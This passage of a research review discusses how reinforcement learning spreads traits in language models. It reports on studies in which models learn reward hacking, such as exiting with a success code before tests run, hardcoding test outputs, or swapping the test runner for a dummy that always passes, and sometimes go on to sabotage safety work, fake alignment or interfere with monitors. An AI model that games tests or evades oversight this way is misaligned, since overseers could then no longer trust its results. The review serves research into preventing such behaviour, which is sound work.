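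The researchers checked some of the less interesting explanations for this result. The trait-trained model refused more often, in 23.9 percent of the alignment evaluations compared with 13.2 percent for the baseline, but it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when they compared only questions that both models answered. It also gained 4.7 points on difficult science questions and 7.1 on software tasks, so greater skill may account for part of the improvement in health advice, though it does not explain why the model cheated less on impossible tasks.

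The grader account from the o3 experiments is harder to exclude. A model might learn that graders like honest, careful answers, and give them whenever it seems likely to be graded. To reduce this problem, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked at the 16 evaluations built from real user conversations. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but by only 3.6 points on average. They accept that awareness of being evaluated may still contribute. Højmark and colleagues' method for changing a model's beliefs could test this directly, using documents in which the grader prefers confident answers to honest ones.

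It is also unclear how many traits changed. If a single trait of good character accounted for the scores on all the evaluations, a model that did well on one should do well on the others. Across OpenAI's released models, the average correlation between evaluations was 0.107, which is above chance but weak. The pattern that best summarized all the scores explained 28.2 percent of their variation, compared with the 15 to 21 percent expected by chance. These results fit several partly related traits better than one. The researchers did not examine the models' internals, so the study does not show which representation RL strengthened.

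The new behaviour was fairly stable. A prompt telling the model to play a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, but the trait-trained model's only from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt to be a careful adviser helped both models about equally. The trait-trained model also held up better under harmful fine-tuning than a model that had received no RL, but ordinary RL might have given the same protection.

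OpenAI did not publish its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, built an open version using their own synthetic conversations and public RL tasks. They used LoRA to train GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, each with 16 rollouts on 32 prompts. The main results held up. The model improved on the traits in domains left out of training, improved on alignment benchmarks, and was harder to push into harmful characters. The effects were much weaker on two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic conversations were not good enough to improve these models, and that newer models have less room for improvement. Both explanations are plausible but untested.

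### Rewarding cheats

RL often rewards cheating by accident. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, found that a model that learns to cheat can change in other ways too. Anthropic used coding environments from its own production training that the model could cheat, for example by ending the program with a code that signals success before any test has run. The model learned about such loopholes either from its prompt or from synthetic documents, and RL then rewarded it for passing the tests. Around the time it learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage safety work, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share its developers' values.

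Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun this experiment, because the model and the environments are private. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt it with open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families, using programming-contest problems and three loopholes. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that the models usually learned to cheat, but the wider effects varied. With documents and no hints in the prompt, a small Olmo model had the highest average rate of misalignment, 12.8 percent. About 84 percent of that average came from one test, in which the model framed a colleague 65 percent of the time. The same model gave misaligned answers to only 2.5 percent of the questions from Betley and colleagues.

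As a baseline, the team also ran the same RL with the loopholes closed. The larger Olmo model was significantly more misaligned than its baseline, but the evidence for the smaller one was weaker because its baseline had also drifted toward misalignment. When the team combined documents with hints in the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B became significantly *less* misaligned.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of software tasks with loopholes, without using documents or hints. Both models found loopholes themselves, and GPT-OSS even replaced the program that runs the tests with a dummy that always reports success.

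The cheating carried over to unfamiliar tasks, including a chess environment. Otherwise the models hardly changed. The rate of misaligned answers to the questions from Betley and colleagues stayed at around 1 percent. Scores on Anthropic's six tests of sabotage and similar behaviour were close to zero, except that Kimi sometimes interfered with a monitor, as it had before training.

In new environments, the models often tried the first trick they thought of and then stopped, although a little searching would have revealed an easier one. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them, not a general drive for reward or a malicious character. Højmark and colleagues found that cheating versions of the same two models sided more with graders on coding style, so some of the change went beyond the tricks, but it stayed within coding.

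### Why cheating spreads in some models

| RL study | What earned reward | Preparation | Change outside training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (OpenAI) | Inaccurate advice, insecure code | None described | Broad misalignment in many domains |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Beneficial traits | None | Better on 44 of 53 evaluations |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues (Anthropic) | Passing tests, by cheating if need be | Documents or hints | Misalignment across all tests |
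| UK AI Security Institute | Same | Documents, hints or both | Inconsistent |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Same | None | More cheating, no broad misalignment |

The rewarded traits and the bad advice had broad effects without any preparatory documents or hints, so RL doesn't need these to shift a model's character. The breadth of the effect may depend on how clearly the rewarded behaviour points to a type of character. Dangerous medical advice harms the person who asked for it, and it is hard to imagine a well-meaning adviser giving it. Tricking an automatic test is more ambiguous, because the person doing it could be a fraud or a programmer enjoying a puzzle.

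A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Let $c$ be the share of rollouts in which the model cheats. Let $m_1$ be how often it acts as a malicious character when it cheats, and $m_0$ how often it does so when it is honest. The overall rate is

$$m = c\,m_1 + (1-c)\,m_0$$

Suppose RL raises $c$ from 5 to 95 percent and leaves $m_1$ and $m_0$ unchanged. If $m_1$ is 10 percent and $m_0$ is 0.1 percent, the overall rate rises from 0.6 to 9.5 percent. If the model treats cheating as a puzzle, so that $m_1$ and $m_0$ are both 0.1 percent, the overall rate stays at 0.1 percent no matter how much it cheats. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measurements of this sort, called trait selection decomposition, which quantifies which training pressures make a trait more common.

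The evidence on how models construe a cheat is mixed. The security-course experiment supports the idea, but Nadaf did not see the same contrast in the Qwen model. The insecure code led to misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2 percent of cases, and the supposedly harmless educational version in 4.5 to 8.0 percent. In Yudelson and Ivanov's study, GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, which suggests it did not see the cheat as innocent. They also added a prompt that called cheating profoundly unsafe and a sign of a misaligned model. The models briefly cheated less, then went back to it, and their scores on the misalignment tests stayed the same. However, their reasoning never mentioned the prompt, so they may have learned to ignore it without seeing themselves as disobedient.

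Documents could make the difference by teaching a model that the separate tricks are all cases of "reward hacking", a concept that text often links with bad AI systems. The cheating studies' results roughly fit this explanation. Anthropic found strong effects, the UK team found some, and Yudelson and Ivanov found none. But Anthropic and the UK team also saw misalignment when they used only hints in the prompt. Documents can also raise misalignment before any RL, as they did in two of the UK team's four models, though Anthropic had not observed this. Researchers who measured misalignment only at the end of training would attribute that rise to RL.

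The choice of model probably matters, though not in a simple way. GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 do become broadly misaligned when researchers fine-tune them on bad examples. In a discussion of Yudelson and Ivanov's post, one reader suggested that Claude models have a more consistent character across situations, so changing their behavior in one situation changes it in others. Yudelson or Ivanov replied that this might matter more in RL, where the model learns from its own answers. The difference between the two versions of o3-mini also suggests that the starting character matters in RL. Another reader pointed out that pretraining data now contains many accounts of coding agents that cheat but otherwise behave well. A recent model that learns to cheat could adopt that character instead of a villain's.

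The variety of loopholes is a less promising explanation. The UK team suspected that their models had merely memorized three tricks and expected a varied set to cause more misalignment, but Yudelson and Ivanov used a varied set and found less. However, almost all of their tasks were about software, and varying the subject may increase misalignment more than varying the tricks. Nadaf found that in supervised training, a fixed number of bad examples caused more misalignment when spread over four domains. This fits the earlier example of ten games with shared features.

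Part of the disagreement could also come from the tests. The UK team found that the original automatic judges had counted gibberish and evasive answers from open models as misaligned, so it replaced the judges and dropped two tests. Standard questions can also miss real changes. A model that OpenAI trained to cheat on real coding problems scored 0 percent on the main misalignment test, but it deceived people and undermined oversight more often, and its toxic persona feature had become more active. Yudelson and Ivanov's sabotage tests should have caught changes like these, but a reader asked whether misalignment might appear only with prompts like those in training.

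Published results may also exaggerate how often cheating spreads. According to a comment in the same discussion, several private attempts to produce emergent misalignment by rewarding cheating in RL failed, and nobody published them.

Yudelson and Ivanov have released their trained models, so other researchers can check whether RL changed the model's character in ways the tests missed. These researchers could use Nadaf's method to find the activation directions that represent a reckless speaker in the original GPT-OSS-120B, then measure the cheating model's activations along those directions on ordinary questions. If the activations have shifted on these questions, RL has changed the model's character. If they have shifted only on programming tasks, the model has learned to act like a cheat in that one setting.

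## Choosing and wording training environments

A developer who wants a model that trades well without pursuing money elsewhere can change the training tasks, their wording, or the way training updates the weights. The best-supported choice is to include tasks in which making more money does not earn more reward. In some experiments, prompts that permit cheating during training have also limited the spread of cheating. Nobody appears to have tested whether replacing a word such as "profit" makes a difference. A model that has learned to please its grader could keep doing so after most of these changes.

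### Auditing the rollouts

Before training, the developer can run the trading game many times and note which concepts appear only in the high-reward rollouts. This check should cover the model's reasoning as well as its trades. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues, on theoretical grounds, that RL can reinforce the motives at work in a rollout along with its output.

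*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides a simple estimate of how fast a behaviour will grow. If it appears in a fraction $\pi$ of rollouts, and those rollouts have a mean advantage of $\bar{A}$, then each batch of training raises its log-weight, a measure of how strongly the model favours it, by

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta\cdot\pi\cdot\bar{A}$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Take the four runs that ended with profits of $90, $40, $10 and −$20, and suppose that in this version the model also advises simulated clients. An audit might find the following:

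| Concept | Runs in which it appears | $\bar{A}$ | $\pi\bar{A}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | All four | 0 | 0 |
| Winning ("beat the market") | $90, $40 | +0.86 | +0.43 |
| Misleading a client | $90 | +1.48 | +0.37 |
| Risk (most of the cash in one stock) | $90, −$20 | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| Caution | $10, −$20 | −0.86 | −0.43 |

Misleading a client happened only once, but training reinforces it almost as much as talk of winning because it happened in the best run. Profit appears in every run, so training won't make the model mention it more often. But the concept is active during every rewarded trade, so it can become a cue for those trades. The developer therefore needs one list of concepts that distinguish the better runs and another of concepts that are always present.

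The Beam team fitted the constant on one training run, and the equation's predictions then correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. The reward targeted the behaviours that were measured, so the result only indirectly supports using the equation on concepts that happen to accompany reward.

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school maths with RL and tracked 15 internal features that the reward did not target. Before training, five were more active in correct answers, five were more active in wrong answers, and five had no clear link with correctness. Over 20 updates, the first group generally became more active and the second less active, while the third stayed near its starting level overall. An audit before training can therefore indicate which way a feature will move. The researchers did not identify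 what the features represent, so none is known to be a concept like money.

### Four versions of the trading game

The audit gives different results for different versions of the game. The last column below contains predictions, because no published RL study has compared such versions.

| Version | Present in every run | More common in the better runs | What could carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Make a high profit", in dollars | Money, trading, a running total | Winning, perhaps risk | Pursuing money in budgets and advice |
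| "Score many points", with the same stocks | Games, trading, a running total, and money by implication | Winning, perhaps risk | Playing to win in quizzes and contests |
| "Collect zorbs", with boxes in place of stocks | A running total | Success, perhaps risk | Raising any prominent number |
| Profit, but with a penalty for misleading a client | Money, trading, clients | Profit and honesty together | Honesty towards clients, with profit still a goal |

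In the fourth version, the size of the penalty matters. If the grader sets the reward to zero for any run with a false statement, the $90 run has an advantage of −0.35, so training discourages the lie. But the honest run that lost $20 has an advantage of −1.27, so training discourages the honest loss much more. If the grader gives any run with a false statement a reward of −100, the $90 run has an advantage of −1.58, the lowest of the four.

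The developer could also hide the running total, since Che and Wu's models stayed honest if they had never seen a payoff display. This is the closest RL evidence on presentation, but it may not apply fully to the trading game, where the model can work out its profit from its cash and stocks.

### Tasks that pull two concepts apart

Soubki and colleagues also tested how conflicting cases change what a model learns. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Each prompt included a hint saying that another person had suggested one of the answers. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, so the model could earn it by doing the arithmetic or, when the hint was right, by copying the hint. They varied how often the hint was right and trained three copies of the model at each setting. Afterwards they gave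 every copy questions with wrong hints and checked whether changing the hint changed the model's answer.

| Hints that were right in training | Copies that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

With four options, a hint that is right 25 percent of the time carries no information. At that rate, copying hints earned no more reward than guessing, and the models did not learn to do it. The reward rule stayed the same throughout, so the mix of cases determined whether correct answers strengthened arithmetic or deference to the user. Of the measures in this section, this one has the most direct support from RL on a language model, although the model was small and the concept was another person's suggestion, not money.

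To apply this to the trading game, the developer would add cases in which the model should give up profit. For example, a client needs her savings for an operation next month, so the best answer keeps them in cash even though the stocks rise. The grader gives full reward for the cash plan and little for the profitable one. Because the less profitable plan earns more reward, training can assign some of the credit to the features that represent the client's needs.

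It is hard to say how many such cases are enough. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the levels made a large difference. In the arithmetic experiment, two of the three copies of the model still learned to copy hints when a quarter of the hints were wrong. The number needed may depend on how hard the intended behaviour is to learn. If a model can solve only 40 percent of the problems at first, copying hints that are right 75 percent of the time gives more correct answers, and a model that copies hints gets little practice at arithmetic. A developer should therefore check that the model can already recognise what the client needs before relying on a few conflicting cases.

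These cases should probably be in the training mixture from the start. The agents that Brown and Young trained in two stages kept much of their first preference after the second stage, so adding these cases after the profit games may not undo what those games taught.

Adding conflicting cases may also work better than deleting the profit games. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied unwanted behaviours that a version of Google's Gemini picked up in supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived scenario. Filtering out examples often worked poorly. For some small sets of prompts, removing the prompts left both behaviours in place, but replacing the answers with a different model's removed both, because the model had better answers to learn from. This was supervised training, where the model copies another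 model's answers, so the result may not hold for RL.

### Varying the wording and the subject

*Broadening the training set for alignment* distinguishes between varying the decisions a model has to make and varying the contexts around them. Its example is a network that learns to recognise forks. Seeing forks in different lighting and on patterned surfaces teaches the network to ignore details that don't matter. Forks with two or six tines extend the concept, and a network trained only on forks with three to five tines is quite likely to get them wrong.

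In the trading game, stock names, currencies and the layout of the price table are surface details, like lighting. Varying them should stop the model from tying its behaviour to a phrase such as "profit so far". But it could also strengthen the tie to money, since money would be one of the few things that all the versions share, as in the earlier example of ten games. The developer also needs to give the model new decisions, such as whether to take a profit at a client's expense or to stop trading when the client has enough.

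According to the essay, little research directly tests this approach on alignment. The best RL evidence comes from OpenAI's training on beneficial traits, in which one run used only health conversations and still improved behaviour in other areas. A wide range of subjects may therefore matter less than a reward that clearly favours the intended trait.

Broader training could also backfire if it contradicts the model's other training. The essay describes a hypothetical system that developers train to seek power ruthlessly. In a last step, they train it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant that would never seek power. A strong reasoner might notice the conflict and decide that the last step was wrong about its goals. A model rewarded for profit in thousands of games and for restraint in a few dozen could face a milder version of this conflict. This is an argument by analogy, and no experiment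 in the essay tests it.

### Why the grader is hard to separate from the reward

A developer can design tasks in which making money doesn't earn reward, but doing what the grader rewards earns reward in every task. If a model that aims to please the grader correctly predicts that the grader wants the client's savings kept in cash, it will recommend cash and get the same reward as a model that cares about the client. The same holds for every case the developer adds. More varied tasks might even favour the grader-pleasing model, as *Physics of RL* predicts when the tendency to please the grader transfers well between tasks.

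Pleasing the grader is also only one of several motives that fit training this well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of such motives without singling out reward-seeking, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. vigji's null result on Olmo 3 is another reason for doubt.

Removing the word "score" would probably not solve the problem, because a model can infer that something is grading it. Schoen of Apollo Research reports that models in coding environments reason about a literal "grader" and search for one. OpenAI found that by the end of one RL run, a model reasoned about tests and rewards so elaborately in some scenarios that the researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training.

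Rewording can also hide a motive from a test. Anyone who had tested o3 only with the reward field named "cost" would have concluded that it was indifferent to reward, although Højmark and colleagues found that it increasingly sided with the grader. A developer who rewords the training games should therefore not rely on a test that uses the new wording. Højmark and colleagues' method of changing the model's beliefs depends less on the test's wording.

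A more drastic option is to remove information about graders from the model's training text. In *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) supports removing details of specific environments, because a model that doesn't recognise an environment is less likely to look for its scoring rule. Removing general knowledge about grading seems riskier to Puria. At present, models tend to follow automatic graders literally and pay more attention to intent when they work with people. A model that could no longer tell the two situations apart might take people literally too. Puria does not expect this to be the most likely outcome and offers no experiment, but it follows the same logic as the two-action model, where removing a distinguishing feature lets behaviour spread further.

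Grader-pleasing works only if the model correctly guesses what the grader rewards. OpenAI describes how a model could correctly recognise a test of its alignment but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones. Developers could exploit such mistakes by designing tasks in which the obvious signs of grading are misleading. For example, a coding task's folder could contain automatic tests that don't affect the reward, while the real grader checks whether the program does what the user asked. A model that writes code just to pass the visible tests would get less reward than one that does the task. But with enough of these tasks, RL might teach the model to guess more accurately what the grader rewards.

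### Permission to cheat

If a task rewards cheating by mistake, an honest model gets less reward than one that tries to please the grader, so RL favours the grader-pleasing model. Inoculation prompting is meant to close this gap. During training, the developer tells the model in the prompt that a cheat is allowed or even wanted, so a model that simply follows instructions can cheat and get full reward. The developer drops that instruction when the model goes into use. Redwood Research expects that inoculation prompting could allow well-intentioned motives to fit the training almost as well as reward-seeking.

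MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used such prompts in their experiments on cheating, which largely prevented the spread from cheating to sabotage and other misalignment. *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* tested a separate question, whether the model also stops cheating once the permission is gone. It used Llama 3.3 70B and programming problems that no honest solution could pass, because the researchers had put an error into one of the test cases. The prompt listed all the test cases, so the model could earn the reward by writing the expected outputs into its program.

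After RL with the best general prompt, which told the model to cheat without explaining how, the model still cheated about 50 percent of the time on new problems when the prompt no longer asked it to. Training with a prompt that named the exact cheat reduced that rate to about 0 percent.

The post's simple explanation for this difference is that the specific prompt already made the model cheat much more often at the start of training, so the model had less to learn from RL. If the model cheats in every rollout in a group and earns the same reward each time, there is no learning signal. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the model learning less, rather than from its learning that cheating depends on permission.

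The specific prompt has a drawback: the developer must know the cheat in advance, and could then usually detect it and penalize it or filter it out instead. The general prompt doesn't require this knowledge, but in this test it prevented only about half of the cheating.

Puria raises a different objection, that inoculation might strengthen reward-seeking instead of shifting the credit for cheating from reward-seeking to obedience. The reward-seeking could become tied to other features of the training environments and stay hidden until the model encountered a similar environment, so a low rate of cheating on ordinary test prompts can't rule it out. The developer could check for it by testing the model on prompts that resemble the training tasks but don't contain the permission to cheat.

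### A score that is already settled

The same post also tested spillway motivations, named after the channels that carry overflow safely past a dam. The developer gives the model a weak and easily satisfied wish for a high score on the current task, alongside its wish to do what the user wants. RL with faulty graders then strengthens the wish for a high score. When the model is deployed, the developer tells it that its score will be 1 whatever it does, so only the wish to do what the user wants should affect its behaviour. This method keeps the concept of a score and tries to control what the model does with it.

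The researchers built this into Llama 3.3 70B in three steps.

1. They trained it on synthetic documents about PRISM-4, a fictional assistant with a "score-drive" that works rather like hunger. These made up 5.2 million tokens, which they mixed with 14.4 million tokens of ordinary web text and a small number of documents about cheating.
2. They used supervised fine-tuning on 200 programming problems in which PRISM-4 has not yet satisfied its score-drive and decides to cheat.
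3. They ran RL on the faulty problems, with a prompt stating that the score-drive was unsatisfied.

The model cheated at the following rates on new problems when the prompt stated that it was satisfied. The inoculation results come from the same problems.

| Method | Training before RL | Cheating after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Spillway | Documents and 200 examples | About 10% |
| Spillway without the examples | Documents | About 100% |
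| Best general inoculation prompt | None | About 50% |
| Specific inoculation prompt | None | About 0% |

The comparison gives the spillway method an advantage, since the inoculated models had no preparation before RL. Within the spillway experiments, the 200 examples produced nearly all of the effect. The new prompt alone can't explain the 10 percent, because the model without the examples was given the same prompt and cheated almost every time.

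However, the model may have learned more than the motive from the examples. In one example, it reasons that it would write a clean solution if its score-drive were already satisfied, so it had read a description of the behaviour that the researchers later tested. The examples also used the same cheat as the RL problems, which a developer would not usually know beforehand. Before RL began, the model already cheated on about 40 percent of problems when the prompt called it unsatisfied and on almost none when the prompt called it satisfied, so it again had less to learn from RL.

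As a side effect, when the score-drive was unsatisfied, the trained model cheated even on simple problems with correct tests, where an honest solution would have earned the same score. PRISM-4 was not supposed to do this, and the behavior suggests that the model learned to link "unsatisfied" with cheating instead of considering how to get a score. The researchers attribute this to the examples, which only show cheating. They suggest adding tasks in which the unsatisfied model solves the problem honestly, which is another use of cases that separate two concepts.

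All the RL problems were faulty, so the training taught the model nothing useful, and skipping it would have been better. The experiment can't show how well the method works when RL also has to teach a skill, or whether a model still tries when its score is guaranteed.

### Penalties, removable weights and steering

If the audit links a concept to reward, the developer could also subtract a penalty for it. Soubki and colleagues suggest

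$$r_{\text{new}}(x,a) = r_{\text{task}}(x,a) - \lambda\, s(x,a)$$

where $s$ measures the unwanted trait in the response $a$ to the prompt $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. They did not test this. Its weakness is that $s$ becomes part of the grader, so the model can earn reward by fooling whatever measures the trait.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) proposes a way around this problem called GRAFT. When a monitor detects a cheat, the training program still learns from that rollout but updates only an extra set of weights, which the developer removes after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this could prevent even cheats that the monitors did not detect, and the models still learned the intended task. If updates on similar behaviour share features, the removable weights presumably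 absorb some of the undetected cheating too. For the trading game, a monitor could flag runs in which the model gives profit as its reason for ignoring a client, but nobody has tried GRAFT on a concept of this kind.

A developer could also remove the money direction from the activations during training. In the two-action model, money accounted for 0.6 of the game's overlap with itself and for all of its overlap with the charity. Without the money features, an update on the game doesn't change how the model handles the charity's budget. The update also has less effect on the game itself, raising the probability of investing from 50 to 60 percent instead of 73 percent.

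The experiments on language models show a similar drawback. When Nadaf and Bakman and colleagues removed directions or subtracted activations during supervised training, unwanted behaviour spread less, but the models also learned less of the task. With RL, a model might also learn to use a different vector in place of the removed one, since different vectors can have nearly the same effect on its output.

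*Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* tests whether adding vectors during training improves accuracy. A small Qwen model scored 59.1 percent after ordinary supervised fine-tuning on school maths, and 64.1 percent after fine-tuning with vectors. The researchers added no vector during the test, so the benefit was stored in the weights. Fine-tuning with random vectors lowered the score to 54.8 percent, so the benefit also depended on the vectors' direction.

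In RL, the researchers used a vector that separates correct from incorrect answers to adjust the advantages of wrong answers. This gave the model something to learn from even when every answer in a group was wrong, and the gains carried over to new maths tests. But in programming tasks, the vector conflicted with the direction that made programs pass their tests, and adding a vector again after training removed the gain. These results show that steering can change what training teaches. The experiments measured accuracy, so they provide no evidence that steering can keep a concept such as money from spreading.

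### Measuring the spread during a run

A developer who tries any of these measures needs to know whether it worked, preferably before the run ends. On December 3, 2026, Apollo Research and co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for this kind of question. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more common, so researchers can quantitatively compare explanations they have mostly argued about in words. The team checked it on several models and RL pipelines. A developer could treat "recommends the larger reserve" as a trait and follow it through training.

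Soubki and colleagues had published a related approach in November. They showed that the change in a trait during an RL update follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

$$\Delta T_t = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t, s_t)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\omega_t\,\Delta s_t]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

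Here $T_t$ is the average level of the trait at step $t$, and $s_t$ is the level in one particular response. The weight $\omega_t$ is the probability of that response after the update divided by its probability before. The selection term is positive when the update favours responses that have the trait. The transmission term covers changes in the trait level of the same response, which can happen if the model now represents money along a different direction. If the trait is visible in the text, such as a large reserve in a budget, this term is zero because the trait level doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote the response.

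The prompts for this measurement can come from outside the training tasks. For example, a developer could train on the trading game and measure on charity budgets. Suppose 20 percent of the model's budgets favour the reserve, and an update makes those budgets 1.1 times as likely on average. The selection term is then 0.2 × (1.1 − 1), or 0.02, and the share rises to 22 percent. Adding up these changes over a whole run would show how far the effect had spread and at which updates.

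In Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the final estimate differed from the measured change in hint-following by less than 0.016 on average at every setting. For the internal features in the school maths run, estimated and measured changes correlated at 0.98. These figures show that the method works with a limited number of sampled responses, but they provide little evidence about causes, because the Price equation is true by definition. If the model's budgets shift towards the reserve, the equation will record the shift whether it came from money, winning or greater confidence. To find out which, the developer would still need to train a second copy on zorbs.

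Measuring a concept inside the model is harder than measuring it in the text. Soubki and colleagues read the features at layer 12 and trained only the layers after it, which kept the transmission term at zero. In ordinary RL the earlier layers change too, so a money direction found before training may no longer represent money afterwards. The equation describes changes that have already happened and can't be used to forecast the rest of the run.

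The measurements need to start early. In the school maths run, the features levelled off after three to five updates, while the share of correct answers kept rising. A developer who first checks the charity budgets halfway through a run could find them stable and miss a shift in the first few updates.
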